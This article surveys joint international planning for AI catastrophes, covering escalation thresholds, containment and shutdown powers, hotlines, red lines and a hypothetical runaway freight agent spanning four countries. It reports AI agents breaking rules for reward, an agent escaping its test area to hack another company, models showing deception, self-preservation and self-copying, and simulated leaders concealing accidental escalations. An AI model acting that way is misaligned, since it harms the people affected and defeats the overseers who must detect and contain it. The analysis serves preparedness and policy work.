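# Joint international planning for AI catastrophes, and whether preparing for them fuels an arms race

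## What does it mean for states to prepare together for an AI catastrophe?

Joint international planning for AI catastrophes is work that two or more states do together to prepare for a disaster that an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes or makes possible. It is one form of preparedness, the steps people take before a disaster so they can detect it, respond, limit the damage and recover. Joint planning can range from sharing warnings to rehearsing responses. It mostly concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, which can write software, answer scientific questions and operate computers with little supervision.

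States already prepare together for nuclear accidents and epidemics. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) finds AI harder than those fields in one respect, since the older arrangements grew over decades, typically after a disaster pushed governments to act, while arrangements for AI would have to exist before a disaster. Such arrangements are only beginning to appear. In September 2026 the US and Chinese presidents, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). People disagree about whether steps like this calm the competition between the two countries or intensify it.

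### Three kinds of worst case

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI system. This is close to the definition in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) for the research organisation RAND. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), is a scientific assessment with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations. It uses a stricter definition, under which the system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) lists several other definitions, which differ on whether recovery is possible. A government that adopts the strict definition may leave early, fixable incidents out of its plans, even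 though planning would help most with those incidents.

Suppose an AI agent (a system that plans and carries out tasks by itself) at a Californian company copies its software onto rented servers in four other countries. The company can switch off only its own machines. Gruetzemacher (2026) points out in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that such an incident may start in one country, but once the system has entrenched itself elsewhere, stopping it requires either coordinating with other countries or violating their sovereignty.

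Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems could not yet operate autonomously for long enough to cause it, a finding that soon became dated. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) say in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that some systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward, citing August 2026 investigations of a hacking incident that involved agents from OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. The incident ended with the developer publishing a technical report, so it was not loss of control in the strict sense, but an early-warning system would have to cover events like it.

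In catastrophic misuse, by contrast, an AI system may follow its instructions while making a user who already intends harm more capable, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes. A small group might use a model to solve the laboratory problems involved in making a dangerous virus, then release the virus at an airport. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology protocols. They also stress that this result leaves out other obstacles, since a novice still has to get equipment and regulated materials and carry out difficult procedures. States can misuse AI too, for example to attack another country's power grid. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece on the site of a Geneva security-policy centre, reports that government analysts have already documented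 hostile states automating cyberattacks with frontier models.

Viruses cross borders, and so do AI tools that could be misused to make them. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained model's files, so anyone can run the model without the developer's oversight. In a survey of AI tools for biology cited by Bengio and colleagues, 23% of the top-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. The attacker, the developer and the victims could easily be in three different countries.

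The remaining worst case is an AI failure during a crisis that a rival mistakes for an attack. For example, during a standoff over Taiwan, an automated American cyber-defence system might trace an intruder into a Chinese military network and disable an early-warning server there. Nobody in Washington would have ordered this, but to Beijing it would look like the start of a strike. The malfunction itself might do little damage, and the catastrophe would come from the other state's response. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites the AI policy researcher Chris Meserole's view that such an accident would be exceedingly difficult to de-escalate, and adds a reason specific to AI: engineers often cannot convincingly explain why a model failed or promise that it will not fail again.

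The simulation in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) gives some idea of how the misreading happens. Language models played the leaders of rival states in nuclear crises, and in 18 of 21 games, the simulation turned a player's move into an unintended escalation. The player responsible was privately notified, but no model ever told its opponent that the escalation was an accident, and opponents treated accidents as deliberate aggression. Accidents were frequent because of the game's rules, so their frequency is not evidence about real crises. The models' failure to disclose them is more worrying, although human leaders, who have used hotlines before, might well behave differently. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) adds that AI could make it harder to tell who carried out an attack, and could turn a minor crisis into a major war without the usual intermediate steps.

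A government may not know at first which of these it is facing. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* observes that AI harms often lack the clear boundaries of a reactor accident or an outbreak. A runaway agent that breaks into foreign networks would look much like a foreign attack for the first few hours. A state would probably have to warn others before it understood the cause.

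### Preparedness, prevention and arms control

Preparedness starts from the possibility that prevention and arms control both fail. Prevention makes a disaster less likely. It includes testing a model for dangerous abilities before release and alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Arms control limits what states build, for instance by capping the computing power that anyone may use to train a model. One argument for such limits, made in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), is that a race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) carries so much danger of war that mutual restraint serves every state.

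Gruetzemacher limits his framework to responding after a system has begun operating outside human control, and to resilience, meaning changes to infrastructure and institutions that make such an event survivable. He argues that resilience is politically easier than a pause in AI development because it can begin immediately and does not require anyone to slow down. That seems right for food reserves and backup power. It is less convincing for the severe end of his framework, which includes shutdowns across several jurisdictions, and he concedes that regulating dual-use technologies (those with both civilian and harmful uses) would be politically harder.

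Most proposals mix the categories. Somani and colleagues recommend emergency exercises, which are preparedness, along with better protection for model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which is mostly prevention. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is an arms-control plan that would limit what people may do with advanced chips, but it also calls for hotlines.

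Both documents call for governments to track computing hardware. Somani and colleagues want this to help detect a loss of control, while the proposed agreement needs it to support limits. Both purposes would require much the same list of data centres. A state that gives a rival this list for use in emergencies also gives it information that an arms inspector, or a military planner choosing targets, would want. Whether a measure is preparedness or arms control often depends on how a government intends to use it, which a rival cannot directly check.

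### What people mean by a race

An *arms race* is a competition in which each state builds up or speeds up because its rival does. Before 1914, for example, Britain and Germany each built battleships in response to the other's.

It is unclear whether competition over AI is an arms race. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) reports the defence analyst Paul Scharre's argument that it is not, because AI is a general-purpose technology that cannot be counted like a weapon, and because military spending on it falls far short of the abnormal growth that marks real arms races. Rendall and colleagues likewise find little public evidence that China is racing towards superintelligence, though they warn that it may feel compelled to if the idea of a race becomes widely accepted. Whether or not there is a race, policymakers and industry leaders use the idea of one to resist regulation at home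 and to reduce international initiatives to statements of principle, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025).

Scharre thinks the competition looks more like an ordinary *security dilemma*, in which steps one state takes for its own safety can look threatening to another, which then responds in kind, even if neither wants a contest. A government might develop cyber tools to shut down a runaway AI anywhere in the world, and its rival would see that the same tools could shut down its own data centres.

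*Capability spillover* occurs when safety or defensive work also helps someone build more powerful or more dangerous AI. Bengio and colleagues give the example of software that automatically finds security flaws, which defenders can use to repair the flaws and attackers can use to exploit them.

*Risk compensation* means taking more risk because protection makes accidents seem less harmful, as when a driver with better brakes follows the car ahead more closely. Similarly, an AI company with a trusted emergency shutdown might run experiments it would otherwise have refused. There is little direct evidence of this in AI. Rendall and colleagues come closest, warning that apparent success in aligning AI could make governments and companies complacent, just as decades without nuclear war have led to complacency about nuclear deterrence. But they argue by analogy, and their warning is more about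 successful prevention than about the reassurance of having an emergency plan.

Companies race as well as states, and they compete for customers and investment as much as for national advantage. Bengio and colleagues note that competitive pressure can lead those who deploy AI to cut back on safeguards that are expensive or slow to develop. Rendall and colleagues say that much of the lobbying behind the story of a US-China race comes from the technology industry. A pact between governments would therefore leave some of the pressure in place, because two American companies can push each other to move faster regardless of what China does.

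### Who would do the preparing

The United States and China matter most because the technology is concentrated there. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%, according to the UN's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Companies in the two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models.

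The companies that run AI systems, including OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States, hold the records of what those systems do, so they would often be the first to notice that something had gone wrong. They can also cooperate to some extent. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in the year to stress-test each other's public models.

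Several governments have also set up AI safety or security institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, to test models and study their risks. China's bodies in this field include the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, whose safety benchmark is cited in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026).

Middle powers are states with some influence over AI but few or no frontier models of their own. According to the GCSP piece, South Korea and Brazil have passed AI laws, and the United Arab Emirates has a framework for frontier risks. Singapore's safety institute hosts *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which sets out an international research agenda. Such countries can convene talks between rivals, but the UN panel found that most states, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. They would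 depend on others for warnings in an emergency, even though it could reach them just as quickly.

### Two rival hypotheses

One hypothesis is that preparation raises competitive pressure because emergency powers and cyber tools alarm rivals, defensive research contributes to more capable systems, and feeling protected encourages developers to press on. The other is that joint preparation lowers the pressure because rivals who plan together learn to tell an accident from an attack and gain some experience of cooperating. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues along these lines that Washington and Beijing need to get into the habit of talking before a crisis. The GCSP piece cites civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance, where states began with narrow, practical measures and built larger arrangements on them.

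Both claims could be true, since the first applies most naturally to a state preparing alone and the second only to states preparing together. Even when a state prepares alone, the threat to others depends on what it does. A country that stores grain and installs backup power threatens nobody, but one that practises disabling foreign data centres plainly threatens other countries.

Including the rival in planning should help most with the security dilemma, because each side learns something about why the other is preparing. The benefit is much less clear for capability spillover and risk compensation. Spillover could get worse if the partners exchange technical methods, and a hotline may make both governments feel safer taking chances.

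States may also join such talks for reasons other than cooperation. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, quotes former officials who value the talks for what Washington can learn about Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. Talks held for that reason can still be useful, since each side can study the other's weaknesses and still benefit from a working line of communication in a crisis. The risk depends largely on what they share. A contact number reveals almost nothing, but a tested method for disabling a rogue AI agent might also work against a rival's properly working one.

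## What would responding to an AI emergency require, and which steps need other states?

Responding to an AI emergency means detecting the problem, deciding how serious it is, stopping it from spreading, repairing the damage and informing the public. Companies would do much of the early work because they run AI systems and data centres. Governments would have to step in if a company could not or would not act, or if the problem reached another country.

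Research on responding to AI emergencies is recent. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, examined how well the US federal government could handle three hypothetical crises: an AI system escapes control while speeding up AI research, a foreign actor steals a powerful model's weights, and users get past a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. They drew on counter-terrorism and pandemic planning, where officials prepare for threats without knowing what form they will take or when they will come. They found no mention of AI risk in the government's National Preparedness Report. Their proposals included a dedicated emergency unit, a hotline staffed by people who can recognise an AI emergency, inspectors based inside AI companies, and regular drills.

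Only one of their ten recommendations concerns other countries. It calls for track 2 dialogues (talks between experts from rival countries who are not officially representing their governments), agreed red lines, and a quick way to communicate in an emergency. Later work has mostly kept this domestic focus. Gruetzemacher says one of the most significant limitations of his framework is that it doesn't discuss international coordination. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) studies American shutdown powers and also leaves the subject out. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) does list severe cross-border incidents among the things to prepare for.

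### Detection

Developers are usually best placed to notice a problem. Somani and colleagues found that detection depends on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring afterwards, with few outside checks. Models may behave differently in tests than in real use, and developers can hardly monitor open-weight models. Researchers have seen early signs of deception, self-preservation and self-copying in advanced models, but they disagree on which abilities could lead to a loss of control and which warning signs matter most.

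Sometimes the victim notices an AI incident before the developer does. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI took a week to realise that its agent had left the test area, and by then the FBI already had a report of the breach, according to Fortune (2026). If the victim and the developer are in different countries, the victim's government knows about the damage but not the cause, and the developer's government, which could find the cause, may not know about the damage.

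Developers can't detect some other incidents at all. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, mention state-run influence campaigns that produced no signal in any developer's systems and that only intelligence agencies and journalists uncovered. Loss of control may also build up slowly, as the Institute for Security and Technology expects in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, which sets out a five-level warning scale. The last level describes large-scale harm that corrective measures no longer stop. A scale like this would be most useful if several governments adopted it, since a foreign official can't interpret "level 3" unless both sides use the same levels.

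Governments also lack the power to demand information. In Britain, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the absence of mandatory incident reporting as one of ten gaps in the country's AI safety rules. The AI minister told Parliament that the government was considering how operators of essential services could identify and report near misses (Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026).

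### Escalation

After someone notices a problem, someone has to decide whether it is an emergency. An *escalation threshold* is an agreed point at which an incident triggers an emergency response or a warning to another state. Somani and colleagues found no clear escalation threshold for loss of control, and no consistent approach in AI companies' published safety frameworks. They recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition and criteria, that developers write and practise escalation procedures, and that governments consider mandatory reporting and protect employees who raise the alarm.

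Their definition of loss of control includes failures of oversight whose consequences are only "potentially catastrophic". Officials can therefore act before any harm has occurred, but they have to judge how likely or how large the harm must be. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) tries to make this judgment easier by separating three degrees. A *deviation* causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain, *bounded* loss of control does great damage that people can still contain with difficulty, and *strict* loss of control is permanent and as severe as human extinction. These degrees help with planning but would help less on the first day of an incident, because responders won't know how hard the incident is to contain until they have tried.

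Several jurisdictions now set deadlines for reporting AI incidents. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) notes that California gives developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident. The European Union's voluntary code of practice allows two days when an incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure.

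But the clock starts only when an event counts as an incident. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) finds that most of the Californian and European triggers require confirmed harm. For example, if somebody copies a model's weights out of a Californian company, the law treats this as a critical safety incident only once it has led to death, injury or property damage. The company might never learn of that harm, because it would happen elsewhere. Californian officials said that even the Hugging Face breach fell below the state's threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the research organisation GovAI.

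Gomez and colleagues propose criteria for deciding when an incident needs other countries. They borrow from World Health Organization rules that require a state to report even a single case of smallpox. Three kinds of event would trigger an immediate warning, even before any harm occurs: an AI system helps someone work towards a weapon of mass destruction, a model's weights leave the developer's hands, or the developer loses control of the system. Other incidents go through a series of questions about how severe the harm is, whether it spreads across borders and whether it is permanent.

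When the researchers applied the criteria to ten incidents, five warranted international coordination, two a lesser alert and three no response. One of those three involved military targeting, which was excluded because the criteria follow existing laws that exempt military systems. That is a serious gap for joint planning, since a military malfunction during a crisis is the accident a rival is most likely to mistake for an attack. The test reveals this gap, though ten hand-picked cases cannot show how often the criteria would work in practice.

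The two leading AI powers are building their procedures separately. Zhang and colleagues describe a Chinese national plan that lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, and guidelines that sort incidents into ten types and four levels of severity. In the United States, the White House's AI task force told developers in October 2026 to disclose incidents immediately, and put a senior defence official in charge of designing a way to do so (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). But reporting is only the first step, and the policy organisation The Future Society points out that no US federal plan covers what happens after a system crosses a dangerous threshold.

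### Containment

*Containment* means measures that stop an AI system or its effects from spreading once an incident has begun. Colgan and colleagues describe a series of responses, ordered from most to least targeted. The developer or the company using the system watches for trouble, then cuts the system's network access and cancels its credentials. The developer can also switch the model off. If that fails, the data centre's operator can shut down the building, network companies can disconnect it and, as a last resort, the utility can cut its electricity. Most of these steps depend on private firms, which may be unwilling to act or may be unreachable.

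Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state authorities in the United States could lawfully cut a data centre's power quickly, and that they would realistically have to go through the courts. Cutting the power might not work anyway, because in two recent events data centres that lost their grid connection kept running on backup power. Running a model also takes much less computing power than training one, so a runaway system could be running at any of many small, inconspicuous sites.

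Several proposals would give governments new powers over AI developers. A bill by two US congressmen would let the federal government shut down rogue models in an emergency (Scroxton, 2026, *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law*). *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes requiring developers to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, after which the agency could coordinate containment. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, wants the government to be able to obtain information from AI companies, direct their actions and restrict access to models during a crisis, according to a summary of its report by the law firm Burges Salmon.

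The British government has rejected a shutdown power, saying in September 2026 that the country "cannot simply turn AI off", as Lloyd (2026) reports in *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'*. It argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if the model remained available abroad, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). Another reason for caution is that *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, an amendment by the MP Alex Sobel, defines an emergency so broadly that it could include a fairly ordinary hack in which an AI system played some part.

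The government is right that it cannot switch off a model in Virginia, but another country might want it to stop one running in Britain. A government can grant such a request only if it has the power to order a local data centre to disconnect a server quickly. Domestic shutdown powers are therefore part of a state's contribution to joint planning, even if they do little to protect it from systems elsewhere.

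Somani and colleagues doubt that containment would work reliably even if governments had the necessary powers. They consider firewalls and malware detection essential but warn that these may not be enough, and that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. They want developers to prepare fast, flexible measures, and they call for more research on containment methods. This research is at an early stage, so officials writing an emergency plan today would have to rely on tools that may not work.

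#### Costly cases and impossible ones

Gruetzemacher's taxonomy first separates cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from cases where it would be impossible. For the extremely costly cases, he calls for a plan to contain the system, remove the threat and recover. In the impossible cases, no response would help, so people have to prepare beforehand to make regaining control possible, even if it would still be extremely costly. For example, engineers could build robots that stop working unless they regularly receive authorisation from a facility that people control, and power plants could keep a physical off-switch that no hacker can override.

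He then divides the costly cases into accidents and adversarial incidents, in which an AI system deliberately undermines human control. Accidents call for *circuit breakers*, automatic stops like the rules that halt share trading when prices plunge. Adversarial incidents call for *escalatory measures*, which officials authorise one step at a time and keep in place until they verify that the system is contained.

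Both kinds of measure fall into three classes. Class 0 measures stay within a single data centre and need no outside infrastructure. Class 1 measures restrict computing or networks more widely, and Class 2 measures shut down critical infrastructure such as electricity.

A circuit breaker resets quickly, which suits an accident but could be dangerous if the AI system is still working against its operators. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that responders would need to tell these two situations apart and that his framework does not explain how. Responders might also be facing a human attacker. Officials would probably begin with the measure that would do the least harm if their guess is wrong, such as disconnecting particular servers. If the servers are abroad, that usually means asking another government for help.

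#### The cost of drastic measures

Gruetzemacher suggests that governments should use each class of measure only once an incident does about as much damage as the measure would. That threshold is extremely high for a widespread electricity shutdown, which he expects to disrupt medical care, food and water, probably for billions of people. Even a network outage lasting several days could make supply chains collapse. He would reserve the most drastic measures for cases where humanity is about to lose power to AI systems, and would require very strong evidence and approval at the highest political level. He admits that such evidence may be hard to get quickly.

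He argues that stockpiles and backup systems would make leaders more willing to order a necessary shutdown, because it would hurt people less. Food is probably the easiest place to start, since researchers have already studied how to feed people after a catastrophe, but he finds that no state has acted on their work.

Getting other states' consent is another obstacle. Power grids and data networks cross borders, so a government that shut its own down would hurt neighbours who had no say in it. Cutting networks inside another country without its permission would look like an attack. A worldwide shutdown would need agreement from every state with significant infrastructure, including some that doubted there was an emergency. The shutdown could also cut the lines those governments were using to negotiate, unless they had kept a separate communication line.

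States are unlikely to reach such an agreement in the middle of a crisis. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) found that international negotiations moved too slowly to help.

### Recovery

Containment only stops an incident from getting worse, and the shutdown itself does more harm every day. Before anyone lifts the restrictions, Gruetzemacher says, responders have to remove the threat, or the incident will start again. After an accident, this may be as simple as switching off the mechanism that made several systems act together, but it would be much harder after an adversarial incident. He suggests restarting machines in a limited diagnostic mode until responders confirm that the threat is gone. Replacing the affected hardware would be safer, but he doubts that anyone would choose this unless the damage was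 close to existential.

Each government can run this process on its own territory, but the timing affects other countries. A country that reconnects its servers after three days could undo the work of a neighbour that is still checking.

Investigators also need to find out what went wrong. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* proposes giving a government agency access to the model and its documentation for this purpose. GovAI notes that the EU's rules require no independent outside investigation, and that the voluntary investigations of some recent incidents left important questions unanswered. A foreign government whose hospitals or ports were harmed would have even less access and depend on what the developer or the developer's government chose to share.

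### Telling the public

The steps Gruetzemacher finds in earlier work on loss of control run from detection to recovery but leave out public communication. This omission is strange because people would need to know whether to stop using a service, whether their hospital was still open and whether their country was under attack. At present the public mostly learns of incidents from whoever chooses to disclose them. According to GovAI, news of the recent ones came from independent researchers and from disclosures by AI firms, companies breached by those firms' agents, and government testers.

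A minister who speaks early may get the cause wrong, but silence lets rumours spread. Foreign governments will also be listening. If the minister blames a foreign attack on the first evening and engineers find a malfunction two days later, the accusation will be hard to withdraw. It would be safer to describe the damage, admit that the cause is unknown and inform the other country before the broadcast.

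Under the EU code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which makes companies more willing to come forward. States could copy this principle. Governments might warn each other sooner if they had agreed that a warning did not mean accepting legal blame.

### An invented case in four countries

In a hypothetical case, an American freight company runs an AI agent that books cargo space. The agent uses a licensed copy of a frontier model and runs on servers the company rents in the United States, Germany and Malaysia. It starts breaking into ports' computer systems to move the company's customers' containers to the front of the queue. The break-in at Hamburg disables the port's system for tracking dangerous chemicals. Nobody told the agent to do any of this. The company sees nothing unusual in its records and refuses to stop a profitable service.

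| Time | What happens | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | The port of Hamburg finds an intruder and calls German officials. | Germany alone |
| Hour 6 | Investigators trace the intruder to a server in Frankfurt, copy its contents and have it disconnected. | Germany alone, if its law allows the order |
| Hour 8 | The copy shows that the agent also runs in Virginia and Malaysia, and that it has entered the port of Ningbo in China. | Germany can warn the others, but cannot act for them |
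| Hour 14 | American officials ask the freight company to stop. It refuses, and they go to court. | United States |
| Hour 20 | Malaysian officials ask for proof before they disconnect a paying customer. | Malaysia, with evidence from Germany |
| Day 2 | Ningbo finds the intruder. Chinese officials see traffic from Virginia and suspect an American operation. | United States and China |
| Day 3 | The servers in Virginia and Malaysia go offline. | United States and Malaysia |
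| Days 4 to 10 | Investigators compare records to establish who gave the agent its instructions. | All four countries |
| Day 12 | The ports reconnect their systems. | Each country alone, preferably at an agreed time |

Germany finishes its part of the response within six hours, but the agent keeps running for another two days because the remaining servers are in other countries. California's reporting law might not have helped, because it places duties on companies that develop frontier models, and the freight company only uses one.

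Preserving evidence can conflict with a fast shutdown. Switching off a server erases its working memory, which may hold the best record of what the agent was doing, but waiting for a full copy lets the damage continue. Germany can decide how to handle this trade-off for servers in Frankfurt, but it has to ask the United States to take care to preserve evidence on servers in Virginia. The Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on cybercrime, already gives some countries a route for such requests. It obliges its members to keep a contact point open around the clock and to preserve computer data quickly when another member asks. The United States and Germany belong to it, but China does not.

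The hardest task is to convince China that no state ordered the intrusion. The most useful records are in the United States, and Chinese leaders have good reason to distrust anything US officials select. A copy made by Malaysian officials would be more persuasive, especially if they made it before anyone made an accusation. Even then, server records cannot prove that no intelligence agency was involved. A more realistic aim is to raise enough doubt about state involvement that Chinese leaders hold off retaliating while the investigation continues.

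By hour 8 Germany knew that the agent was inside a Chinese port, and either Germany or the United States could have warned Beijing. A warning before Ningbo found the intruder would have been more convincing than the explanation that came afterwards. An *incident channel*, a standing line through which governments warn each other of serious AI incidents, would have given either government someone to call. But to make the call, Washington would have had to admit that an American company had lost control of its AI system, when US officials had little more than a German report to go on.

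## What joint arrangements have been proposed?

Proposals for joint planning range from a phone line between two capitals to a worldwide halt in AI development. More ambitious proposals require each state to reveal more about its own AI industry and to check more of what other states tell it.

| What states would agree to do | What each would have to reveal | What each would need to check |
|---|---|---|
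| Warn each other of serious incidents | That something went wrong, and roughly where | Little, though a state could use a false warning to cover an attack |
| Use the same warning signs and thresholds | How it tests its models, and some of the results | That the tests were honest and covered the most capable models |
| Rehearse emergencies together | Who makes decisions, how fast and with what legal powers | Little, since the emergency is invented |
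| Help each other in an emergency | Server records, software flaws and perhaps the model involved | That the request is genuine and the helper takes nothing else |
| Slow or stop development at a threshold | Where its AI chips are and what they are computing | That nobody is carrying on in secret |

Many proposals combine several of these steps, but some people who support a hotline strongly oppose any agreement to slow down.

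### Warning each other of incidents

In October 2026 Senator Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed a secure line to Beijing modelled on the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. The two governments would use it if a major AI malfunction, a loss of control or another serious incident threatened either country's security, according to IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China* (2026). The hotline is a small part of her plan, which is not yet a bill. Most of the measures in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) concern American companies, which would have to pass an independent safety audit before releasing a frontier model. She also wants to coordinate export controls that keep America's best AI away from its adversaries, so she evidently thinks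 the United States can warn China of emergencies while trying to stay ahead of it.

The idea of a US-China channel for AI crises has support across American politics. The Trump administration wanted a "notification mechanism" for serious AI incidents, according to Dominican Republic Post's *What's the US–China AI 'hotline' that Trump plans to pitch to Xi* (2026). The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, put an "AI red phone" first among the five results it wanted from US-China talks that September, in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). R Street, a free-market think tank, opposes enforceable limits on AI, but its *AI Dialogue with China* favours channels for crisis management because they would not constrain American developers.

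A hotline is popular partly because it commits a government to little. Under Cantwell's wording, each government would presumably decide for itself whether an incident threatened the other's security. In the hypothetical freight company case, American officials could have decided that a break-in at one Chinese port did not qualify. The Center for American Progress acknowledges that the United States and China have a mixed record of using hotlines.

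Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, would add regular meetings modeled on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the American and Chinese armed forces discuss encounters at sea. They argue that such talks last when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some practical or strategic value in attending. Officials who had met several times would also find it easier to judge a strange message. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* raises a similar concern about ending up with "a channel rather than a process". It argues that the leaders' endorsement does little unless each country has an agency that can do the work.

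### Agreeing on warning signs and thresholds

Senior Chinese and Western scientists made the best-known attempt to define the danger jointly at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings that began in 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, the scientists asked for a ban on developing AI systems that can copy or improve themselves without human help, seek power, deceive their creators, help build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

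Six months later, in Venice, they added early-warning thresholds, levels of ability that suggest a model may be close to one of these red lines. Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), a model below the thresholds would need only limited testing, while the developer of a model above them would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince the scientific community that the design is safe. In Shanghai in July 2025, the group said some AI systems already showed both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' control. The group also called for red lines that other countries could verify and an international body to coordinate standards.

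The signatories of the Beijing statement include Turing Award winners, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, an Anthropic researcher and executives of Chinese AI companies, and Chinese officials reportedly welcomed it. But the signatories speak only for themselves, and the 2024 red lines will do little until governments decide what happens when a model crosses one. Frontier models have probably crossed some already. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in July 2026 that internal models had hacked other organisations' sites. No international response followed automatically, because no government had agreed to one.

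The Institute for Security and Technology starts instead from observable symptoms. Intelligence agencies have long listed the signs that would precede a crisis, such as troop movements before an invasion, and then watched for them. The institute applies this method to loss of control. In April 2026 one of its staff presented it in Shanghai and Beijing alongside two other American researchers. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) reports that the three found a basis for structured talks, though the evidence is mainly their own impression of the conversations. Still, the method requires relatively little of a government, which could watch for the agreed signs in its own country without accepting any ban.

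The Center for American Progress wants the two governments to define a "genuine security threat" from AI, starting narrowly. The phrase comes from a post by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, which observers widely took as a signal of China's conditions for talks. One condition was that real threats be separated from technological competition, presumably because Beijing suspects that Washington will use safety as a pretext for holding back Chinese companies. The other was that the United States first show that its rules bind American firms. The think tank considers this second condition mostly met, since Washington has restricted the release of some American models but no Chinese ones. That assessment seems generous, because CCTV asked for public rules and outside audits, and the think tank itself describes the American licensing system as secret.

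Testing might be the easiest place to start. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends that the two countries first discuss how to test models for extreme risks. It reports that the Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests, and that an Anthropic co-founder called the results similar to his company's. Each country would still wonder whether the other was hiding its most dangerous model. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong wants scientists from several countries to develop independent checks that do not expose model weights or trade secrets. The Venice signatories asked governments and philanthropists to fund similar research.

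Other proposals would include more countries. GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026) supports a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risk, under which states would agree on shared definitions, minimum safeguards and ways to respond together. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) describes closed-door sessions on enforceable red lines and the institutions countries need for serious incidents. Middle powers have a particular interest in these arrangements, since a direct line between the US and China would not alert Malaysia to a runaway agent using servers in its territory.

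### Rehearsing together

The main proposals don't include joint exercises. Wasil et al. and Somani et al. recommend drills within a country, but neither the Venice statement nor the Center for American Progress's list includes drills between countries.

One likely reason is that an exercise exposes weaknesses. If American and Chinese officials rehearsed the freight company case, the Chinese would see how long the Americans needed to get a court order, and the Americans would learn which Chinese agency could disconnect a server and whether local authorities obeyed it. But each side needs to know these things in a real emergency, when a slow reply might otherwise look like a refusal.

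Reviewing a past incident together would be an easier substitute. The Center for American Progress suggests that American officials open the talks with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face incident and take questions from the Chinese. It cites Helen Toner, who directs a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board. She regards the incident as the most vivid evidence so far of what losing control of advanced AI could look like, and thinks showing such evidence openly is a good way to influence China. The briefing would let Chinese officials say which facts they would have wanted on the first day. If China then presented an incident of its own, the exchange would be fairer and probably easier to repeat.

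ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* recommends a working group that starts with easy forms of information sharing and gradually moves on to real technical and political cooperation. Exercises would fit well in the middle, after officials know each other but before they have to share anything secret.

### Helping each other in an emergency

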